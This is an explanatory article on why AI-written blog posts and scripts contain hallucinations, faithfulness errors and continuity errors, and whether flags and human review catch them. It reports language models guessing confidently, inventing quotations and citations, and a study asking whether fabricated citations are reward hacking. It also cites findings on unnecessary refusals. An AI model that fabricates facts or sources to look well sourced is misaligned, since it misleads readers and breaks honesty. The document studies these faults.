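# Errors and quality faults in AI-written scripts and blog posts, and whether uncertainty flags and human checks catch them

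## What counts as an error in an AI-written script or blog post?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such programs to draft blog posts, articles, video scripts and stories. The drafts usually read well, but they can contain invented facts and quotations, or characters who die in one scene and are alive in a later one. Whether any of this counts as an error depends on the kind of text, since an invented sentence that would spoil a travel blog might improve a thriller.

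### How a language model writes

A model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add, given the request and everything written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the process as a product:

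P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the request, y is the whole reply, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the reply in order.

Suppose a draft has reached the words "The lighthouse was first lit in". The next token will probably be part of a year. The model might give 1871 a probability of 9%, 1868 a probability of 7%, and dozens of other years smaller probabilities. All of these years fit the sentence grammatically, but at most one is correct. The year the model picks becomes part of the text, and the next sentence builds on it, as in "For more than 150 years, sailors have…"

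The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to predict the next token better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels for true and false. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, so larger models make fewer mistakes with them, but the date of a lighthouse follows no such pattern. Post-training then makes the model useful and well behaved, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. It reduces false statements but doesn't eliminate them, partly because guessing scores better on common tests than admitting ignorance.

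Readers are used to treating good prose as some evidence of knowledge, because a human writer who gives the date and architect of a lighthouse in a clean, specific sentence has probably looked them up. This habit is less reliable with a model, which produces true and false sentences by the same process and makes both equally smooth. The probabilities behind each choice may hold some information about which sentences are true, but the finished prose shows only the chosen tokens, not how close the alternatives were in probability.

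### Hallucinations, faithfulness errors and continuity errors

Sorting the errors takes a unit to count. A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may hold several.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis. For example, OpenAI reports that its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A statement such as "most visitors prefer the evening tour" has no basis if nobody has asked the visitors, even if it happens to be true.

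A faithfulness error is a statement that misreports or goes beyond the source the model was given, such as a press release or interview transcript, even if the statement is true. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call the error intrinsic if the output contradicts the source, for example by changing Einstein's birthplace from Ulm to Berlin, and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not contain. They use "hallucination" for both kinds of error and for faulty logic. The word is used just as loosely across the research literature, so two published hallucination rates may measure quite different things.

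A continuity error is a contradiction between two parts of the same script or story.

Here is an invented blog paragraph with its errors labelled. The blogger told the model in notes that the Hartwell Observatory opens to the public next Friday at nine and that under-16s get in free. The blogger also asked it to take all details of the event from the notes and to add one fact about the Moon.

> The Hartwell Observatory opens next Friday at nine, and entry is free for everyone (**faithfulness error**: only under-16s get in free). Volunteers run the evening (**faithfulness error**: this is true but isn't in the notes). Visitors can turn the telescope on the Sea of Tranquillity, where Apollo 11 landed in July 1968 (**hallucination**: it landed in July 1969). "Children always gasp at the craters," says the director, Helen Marsh (**both**: the notes contain no quotation, and the observatory has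 no director of that name).

The labels overlap because they come from different comparisons. Anyone with the notes can find the mistake about tickets in seconds, without knowing anything about the observatory. Checking the claim about Apollo 11 requires a source outside both the draft and the material used to write it.

Now an invented scene from a script:

> NIGHT. Ruth reads her brother's letter and burns it in the sink. "That was the only copy," she says. Tom watches from the doorway, his left arm in plaster.
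>
> MORNING. Tom plays a waltz on the piano with both hands (**continuity error**: his arm was in plaster the night before). Ruth catches the early train to Calder Bay (**no error**: the town doesn't exist, but a fictional script can invent one). She lays her brother's letter on the lawyer's desk (**continuity error**: she burned the only copy).

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define this kind of contradiction formally. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story f. A statement φ in F is a continuity error if

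isTrue(f, F ∖ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Under this definition, φ is an error if the rest of the story implies that φ is false. Ruth burns the only copy of the letter, for example, so it cannot be on the lawyer's desk. The waltz is less simple because nothing in the scene rules out a man with one arm in plaster playing the piano with two hands. Readers know from common sense that he can't. Sclar and colleagues therefore widen the definition to include beliefs that readers bring to the story.

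Under this definition, either the burning or the letter on the desk can count as the error, because each conflicts with the rest of the story. A checker can use logic to find the contradiction, but the writer has to decide which line should go. Whether there is an error at all also depends on the whole story. If the last act reveals that Ruth lied about the only copy, the letter no longer contradicts the rest of the plot and is part of a twist.

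### Where invention is wanted

The invented town of Calder Bay works well in the script but would be a serious mistake in a blog post about seaside towns. The difference is whether the town is "presented as fact", as the definition of hallucination requires. A novelist and a reader both know that the town is made up, so neither is misled, but a blogger's readers may try to book a hotel there. This distinction is easy to apply in most drafts, but some common formats mix fiction with factual writing and take more thought.

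The writer of a historical drama invents nearly all the dialogue, since nobody wrote the real conversations down, and audiences accept it. They are less forgiving of anachronisms, such as a telephone on Abraham Lincoln's desk. Sclar and colleagues list anachronisms as factual errors, a type of plot hole separate from continuity errors, because a script can contain one and still be consistent with itself. Other departures from the record are artistic licence, as when a screenwriter merges two real generals into one character to keep the story moving. If a model merged them and the screenwriter never noticed, the change is a factual error because nobody chose it. A screenwriter who asks a model what an army surgeon carried in 1862 is asking a factual question, so a false answer is a hallucination even though it will end up in a work of fiction.

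A documentary voice-over gets no such allowance, because the audience takes every sentence as fact and has no link to click. Documentary makers seem well aware of the danger. *Filmmaker Survey* (Tyner, Kozanecka and colleagues, 2025), a project that Google ran with several film organisations, asked 146 of them how much various effects of AI worried them. Inaccurate representation scored highest, at 4.1 out of 5. Although 66% did not intend to use AI for scriptwriting, 64% favoured it for researching topics. A false date picked up during research can reach the narration even if a person writes the whole script.

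In a sponsored health post, the source itself may be wrong. For example, a supplement company might send a blogger a brief claiming that its tablets end insomnia within a week. If the model repeats the claim exactly, the draft is false but contains no faithfulness error. Comparing the draft with the brief won't reveal the problem, so a checker needs medical evidence from another source.

Whether an invented detail in a "true story" video is an error depends much more on what the maker has led the audience to believe than on the genre. These videos retell a crime or a rescue with the pacing of a thriller, usually including weather, private thoughts and last words, and a model will supply all of these on request. If the narrator says at the start that everything really happened, even an invented thunderstorm is a hallucination. If a caption says the dialogue is dramatised, viewers know it may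 not be what people actually said, but the names and dates are still factual claims.

### Faults that are not errors

A draft can be free of all these errors and still be poor. The Hartwell paragraph could have read, "The observatory offers a unique opportunity for visitors of all ages to explore the wonders of the night sky." That sentence contains almost nothing to check, so there is little in it to get wrong, but it is vague, it is padding, and it resembles many other sentences. These are quality faults, which waste the reader's time without misleading anybody.

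Sameness is the easiest of them to measure, at least across large collections of text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tracked some stylistic habits common in AI writing. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent on recently published webpages, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words. A single dash doesn't show that AI wrote a page, since people use dashes too. In fiction, the worry is as much about plots and characters as punctuation. British novelists and publishers told researchers they expect AI to make novels blander and more formulaic, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025).

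Quality faults are worth keeping separate from errors because fixing one can cause the other. The quickest way to fix a doubtful date is to delete it, but a draft stripped of all its dates, names and figures contains few errors and little information. Asking for livelier detail tends to add claims that could be false. If only errors were counted, a vague sentence about the wonders of the night sky would rank above a vivid paragraph with one wrong year.

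### How many writers draft with AI

Estimates of how much online writing comes from AI vary because researchers count different things. Bestvater and colleagues ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but that error rate is far too low to explain the rise. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at articles and lists and rated around half of new ones since early 2025 as mainly AI-generated. Both groups had to decide how to classify text that a person outlined, a model drafted and the person rewrote.

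Surveys suggest that far more writers use AI than publish text it generates. In late 2025, Aarhus University researchers surveyed 155 communication professionals, nearly all in Denmark, for the Center for Contemporary Cultures of Text's *How Professionals and Students Use AI for Text and Communication* (2026). They found that 92% used AI at work and 49% used it for first drafts. The closest figure for bloggers comes from a marketing firm. Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* reports that 92.4% of 1,042 content marketers used AI for blogging, including those who used it only slightly. A broader survey of writers, commissioned by a ghostwriting agency, found that only 7% used AI to generate text for publication, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). IBPA's *What's really happening with AI and writers* reports that, in the same survey,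 73% of content marketing writers used AI, compared with 42% of fiction authors.

Screenwriters are more divided. Of 254 Indian screenwriters in Ormax Media's *The Right Draft 2026*, 41% used AI tools at least sometimes, for any purpose. Half said that producers now expect faster work because they assume AI is involved, which leaves less time for checking, even for writers who don't use it. The Writers Guild of America West had seen no evidence that major Hollywood studios were using AI to generate written material, its magazine *Written By* reported in 2025. Video makers are the least well studied of the three groups. The most direct survey, commissioned by a music-licensing company, covered 3,000 professional creators in Britain and the United States in spring 2026. It found that 44% used AI to generate ideas or scripts, according to Net Influencer's *Over 90 Percent of Creators Use AI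 as Licensing Gaps Persist* (2026). That figure doesn't separate creators who only ask for video titles from those who read out a finished script.

Few of these writers say they trust what they get. In the Danish survey only 9% of professionals expressed strong confidence in AI's reliability, and 59% said they almost always edit its output extensively. How much protection that gives depends on what they do while editing, and here some terms need care:

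- A **flag** is any visible mark in an interface warning the user that a passage may be wrong.
- **Verification** means checking a claim against evidence outside the model's own answer.
- **Human review** is a person's reading and approval of a draft before publication, whether or not it includes verification.
- **Overreliance** means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

If an editor tightens the Hartwell paragraph and cuts a comma but leaves the Apollo 11 landing dated 1968 instead of 1969, the editor has reviewed the draft without verifying any of it. The editor has also over-relied on the model for the date.

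## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Some falsehoods in AI drafts come from mistakes in the models' training text, but many others would remain if that text were cleaner. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that pretraining creates pressure towards false statements even if every training sentence is true. They also argue that the tests developers use later reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which released an early version in September 2025. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

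### Telling true statements from false ones

The proof starts with a task that looks easier than writing, which is labeling statements as valid or as errors. Half the statements are true ones of the kind a model trains on, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid problem. It is an ordinary classification task, like telling photos of cats from photos of dogs, and researchers understand well why programs make mistakes at such tasks.

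Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every possible text a probability. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible false ones, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The model counts as labelling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and as labelling it an error otherwise. The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

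Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements it labels wrongly. Since err is at least twice err_iiv minus two correction terms, a model that often mislabels statements must also produce false ones.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is a weak measure of calibration, the match between confidence and how often statements are right. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid and their total probability in the source it learns from. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model gave those texts too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve them.

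Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below it, so the model labels every date as an error, including the right one. True statements make up half the test and are all mislabeled, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

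The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half the test. They share that half equally, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, where |E| is the number of false statements. If the model labels one of them valid, that statement has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output, more than twice its weight in the test. True statements that the model labels as errors need a separate argument. A calibrated model gives the texts below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as they have in the source. Few of those texts are true and each gets a tiny probability, so nearly all of that total goes to false ones.

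A model that answers every request with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem. People seldom write only that sentence, so the model is badly calibrated, and its δ is so large that the bound falls to zero or below.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derived that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as the date of a lighthouse, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

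Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the training text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate what is missing from what appears only once. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear in the log only once. New species are still turning up, and the chance that the next bird belongs to one is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model.

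No training method helps a model with birthdays missing from its training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this with a case in which the missing birthday is picked at random after training. The model's judgments of which dates are valid are already fixed by then, so they do no better than a coin flip. That is an error rate of one half, and a calibrated model's error rate when it generates answers is about double that, so it gets nearly all the missing birthdays wrong.

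Corrections in the full result lower the 20% to about 19% for a calibrated model, given a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person. The supplement shows that the bound is close to the best possible, because a program that memorises every birthday it reads and picks random dates for the rest has an error rate very near it.

Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text. The share that appears only once is close to zero, so the bound predicts no minimum error for capitals, and models in fact rarely get them wrong.

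Language models can also misstate facts that appear repeatedly in their training data. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other people's bibliographies, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, that the model may be poorly suited to the task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model also processes text as tokens instead of letters, so it is bad at counting the letters in a word. Older programs that predicted each word from the previous two could not reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", however much text they were trained on, because they could not use earlier words that identified the person.

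Experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucinations. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of facts seen once in controlled simulations and found that hallucinations rose roughly linearly with that share, starting near zero. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This worsened the model's calibration and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which fits the role of δ in the bound.

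Removing rare facts from the training text to reduce false statements could also lead models to make fewer correct discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, then compared the proposals with results published after the models' training data ended. The models made more correct discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once. A model can produce a new statement, true or false, only if it gives some probability to things it has never read.

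### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could in principle fix these errors. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI preprint, said in a talk about it that there was no reason this stage couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero.

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer, however small the chance of being right. If a question asks for a stranger's birthday, for example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

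How much a model gains by guessing depends on the test. A blind guess earns a quarter of the points on average when there are four options, but almost nothing on an open question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws this distinction and finds the argument weaker for open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading way to compare models. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. When the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly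 higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower the first time because it withheld answers it was unsure of.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that feed influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses real conversations with chatbots and marks replies out of ten. A reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an honest refusal can score lower than a flawed draft. Another benchmark, IFEval, includes tasks similar to what a blogger might request. One is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. IFEval gives marks for following the instructions, so a model that admits it doesn't know the page is unlikely to get any.

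Human preferences also encourage models to sound confident. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Scoring that states the cost of a mistake

Some school exams discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for models, but they would also state the penalty in the question. They call such questions "open rubric".

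Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold t is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% and loses an average of 0.6 points at 60%. Ordinary accuracy scores have no penalty for wrong answers, so t is 0. A penalty of 9 points raises t to 90%.

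To see how such scoring changes which methods look good, the researchers tested four leading models in February 2026. They compared each model's usual answers with a simple check against hallucination:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, it gives the first answer. If they don't, it abstains.

The table shows the average score per SimpleQA question, first without the check and then with it.

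| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

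The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also lowered right answers from 49% to 42%. Most writers would welcome that change, but a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it.

When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for mistakes. The no-penalty result is less impressive because abstaining can't help when mistakes aren't penalized, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

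The models were also poor at following the stated rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The experiment shows that stated penalties would favour a method that reduces errors. But it didn't involve retraining any models, and the idea that developers would then build more cautious ones remains a prediction.

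### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bound applies only to calibrated models, usually those fresh from pretraining, and any model can avoid it by abstaining. It therefore doesn't prove that language models will always make things up, though it is often read that way. OpenAI lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception for this reason. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that, in some areas of mathematics and logic, no program can answer every question correctly. A system that must always answer will therefore sometimes be wrong, but it can avoid errors if it is allowed to abstain and answer fewer questions.

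In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) entirely reject the view that incentives explain confident falsehoods. They blame the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words, and where its training text is thin, it makes up something plausible. They argue that it has no internal record of what it knows, so no reward could teach it when to hold back an answer. They propose an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks answers that fail.

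They also argue that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. This seems weak, since "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and they accept that a model can learn to write it. Their more serious claim is that nothing inside a model distinguishes facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. If so, a penalty for mistakes could only teach it to abstain at random or by topic.

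### Signals of not knowing inside a model

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim by examining the numbers that ten fairly small models from five families compute before they write anything. Some of the study's questions had no definite answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer, or with one of the necessary documents missing.

For each question, the study compared two of the model's scores for the first token of its response: the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer, and that of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. The difference between them correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer or admit ignorance 97.6% of the time. It also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each picked at random, the model leaned more towards answering the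 answerable question about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

So the models did have some signal that they lacked the answer, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov claim. But the signal often did not change the outcome. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%).

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the layers that process a request first built up a preference for answering, and components in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. Strengthening the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals. Strengthening the abstaining components even a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers, so amplifying a weak signal isn't enough to fix the fault.

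An unanswerable question is probably easier to spot than a wrong year in an otherwise accurate paragraph. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) examines a problem closer to the wrong year. A forgotten fact about a familiar name is harder to detect than a name the model has never read, because the unread name is an unfamiliar combination of tokens, while every word in a sentence about the forgotten fact may be familiar. The study still found that models' internal states separated facts they recalled correctly from facts they had forgotten, even when the surrounding text changed.

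*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Yu and colleagues that identified two ways a model can produce a false detail. Either the lower layers hold too little information about the subject, or the information is present but the upper layers select the wrong detail. If a draft gives an observatory the wrong founder, the model may never have learned the founder's name, or it may have learned the name but retrieved someone else's.

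Software that flags doubtful passages relies on a model's internal signals of uncertainty. Growing evidence suggests that these signals are well calibrated in pretrained models and that post-training makes models overconfident, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). Some errors also occur without any such signal, so this software would miss them.

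### What more caution would cost

Yona and colleagues accept that models carry information about their own uncertainty, but they object to relying on abstention because calibration is not enough. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Identifying them requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

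Researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in about 71% of comparisons, which they consider typical of published results. To lower its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even if its right answers had higher confidence in 85% of comparisons, the top of the range the researchers found in realistic factual tests, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. These are simulated figures for short questions, so a writing tool might do better or worse, but they explain why a company may hesitate to make its model more cautious.

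Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express any uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They used three categories (right, wrong and abstain) for simplicity, and they say adapting tests to answers such as "I would guess" would be desirable.

Wei Xing, who works at a university school of mathematical sciences, raises another, commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that answering only above a 75% confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Xing adds that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking whether an answer is reliable takes extra computation.

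Kalai and colleagues respond reasonably to the concern about user experience. A model that responds properly to stated penalties can still guess freely when asked to, just as people guess more in exams than in daily life. However, they admit that users rarely state a threshold, which leaves open how cautious a model should be by default. Their answer on computation is less convincing. OpenAI says that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply report that. But the check in the *Nature* experiment needed two answers and a judgement for each question, which is manageable for one question but adds up over a long article.

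### What writing requests add

Unlike a factual question, a request for a finished post leaves no obvious place for "I don't know". For example, a blogger might ask for 800 words on sleep with three statistics, a quotation from a doctor and a story about a patient. A model with no suitable material can leave gaps, ask for sources or invent the details, but only inventing them produces the draft the blogger asked for.

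*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured this effect for citations by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve models, some only pretrained and others at different stages of post-training. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that did not exist. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

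Across all conditions, post-training raised fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. That fits the idea that models learn to produce text that looks well sourced because nobody checks the sources. Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, with no data on whether the citations were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

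His verdict on whether the rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where conditions most encouraged inventing a source, but it didn't. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, including instructions to supply citations they don't have. The study also relied on one person's labels to validate its automated judge, and the judge sometimes failed to confirm real works, so some of the fabrication rates are probably too high.

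Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably prevent false answers. In the OpenAI preprint, researchers gave a model that instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some requests contain a mistake. If a blogger asks why the Hartwell Observatory moved its telescope to Spain when it never did, a cooperative model may invent a reason. The blogger is less likely to notice the invention because it fits what they already believe. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions that rested on false premises, left out necessary context or asked about an unknown future. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem.

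Models can also get recent events wrong because their training text ends on some date, known as the cutoff, and leaves out later events, however famous. Naboulsi found 45 court opinions from 2023 or later among the questions meant to call for familiar sources, and replaced them all because the models might never have read them. If a blogger asks about last week's election without supplying a report, and the model can't search the web, it may answer with plausible names and margins based on older elections.

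Models can also make faithfulness errors when given a source. The rule about facts seen once doesn't explain these errors, because the correct information is in the request. The model may select the wrong detail, or the document may lack a detail that the draft needs. For example, a press release may spend half its length on a new exhibition without giving the ticket price, and a model asked for a complete visitor guide may invent one. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that reported fabrication rates between 17% and 33% for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering.

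All of these risks grow with length. If a model gets 95% of its claims right and its errors are independent, a post with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. The true figure could be higher because real errors tend to cluster, as when a wrong date early in a draft leads to a wrong anniversary later.

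## Why do AI-written stories contradict themselves and resemble one another?

A model may get the date of a lighthouse wrong because it never learned the right one. Missing knowledge can't explain a contradiction within a script, such as when Ruth burns the only copy of a letter at night and lays it on a lawyer's desk the next morning. The model wrote both scenes, and the script already contained everything it needed to keep them consistent. AI-written stories also tend to share plots and phrasing, which readers can't notice if they read only one.

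### How a model loses track of its own story

Unlike many writers of long stories, a language model has no notes on where each character is and what has happened unless someone builds a tool to keep them, so it has to work out the state of the story again from the text so far. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, attribute much of the drift they observed to this. They add that training a model to predict the next token does not specifically penalise a contradiction that reads fluently. For example, "Tom plays a waltz on the piano" is a likely sentence about a pianist, and it is wrong only because a line in the previous scene says he is in plaster.

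Characters' knowledge is harder to track than objects because each character knows different things. *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark built from full screenplays, therefore separates what is true in the story from what each character knows at each point. Tom saw the letter burn but the lawyer didn't, so it is an error if the lawyer asks Ruth about the ashes, even though the ashes are real.

Length makes all this worse because each new sentence has to agree with everything before it. A story with n facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 499,500 for 1,000. Most pairs are unrelated, so errors don't increase that fast. But Wan and Chen (2026) argue in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the work of staying consistent grows faster than the story does.

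Novels can also contradict themselves because software often has the model write one chapter at a time, working from a summary of the earlier chapters instead of their full text. Wan and Chen followed one such story, in which the characters keep stating their birth dates because a videotape plants false memories in anyone born after 1990. A doctor says she was born in 1961, but a later version of the summary has "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives her birthday as 6 February 1963. By then the summary was more than 4,000 words long, so the model seems to have lost the right year by paraphrasing, not for lack of space.

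### How well software finds contradictions

To test a checking program, researchers need stories whose errors they already know. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja and colleagues made each one by taking a short human-written story, picking a fact from its first act, and having a model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result for a real continuity error, and they found one in about 70% of the stories.

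The finished test had 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted 76% of them correctly, the same as a group of nine English students. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model scored 61%, while guessing would score about 50%.

Newer models do much better, at least on obvious contradictions. Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of conflicting statements in stories of up to 100,000 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported every pair, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. But it also raised many false alarms. When the researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, the model reported a quarter of them as the kind of contradiction being tested. It found some fault with 79% of the 24 pairs, usually because the inserted text changed the style.

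Models and people make different mistakes when they check a story for contradictions. In the study by Ahuja and colleagues, models sometimes treated a character's bluff as a contradiction or objected to magic in a fairy tale. The students rarely misread a story this way but were more likely to overlook a detail.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between people and software. They had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. Their checking program, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, found 55% of the errors. Two professional web novelists found an average of either 14% or 17%, as the paper gives both figures. But the novelists earned a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days, so the result is weak evidence of how many errors a script editor would find with a week to work on one screenplay.

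### How often AI stories contradict themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues then ran their checker on stories from many models. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and sorts errors into 19 kinds. Among models current in late 2025, GPT-5 made the fewest errors, at 0.11 per 10,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52, and the weakest models made more than three.

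The most common errors were muddled timelines and wrong details, such as names, numbers or physical appearance, as when a character's green eyes turn brown. Passages that contradicted each other about geography were on average 31% of the story's length apart, compared with 5% for slips in point of view. An editor can therefore catch a slip from "she" to "I" by reading one page closely, but will probably miss a change in a town's location unless they remember or look up the earlier chapter.

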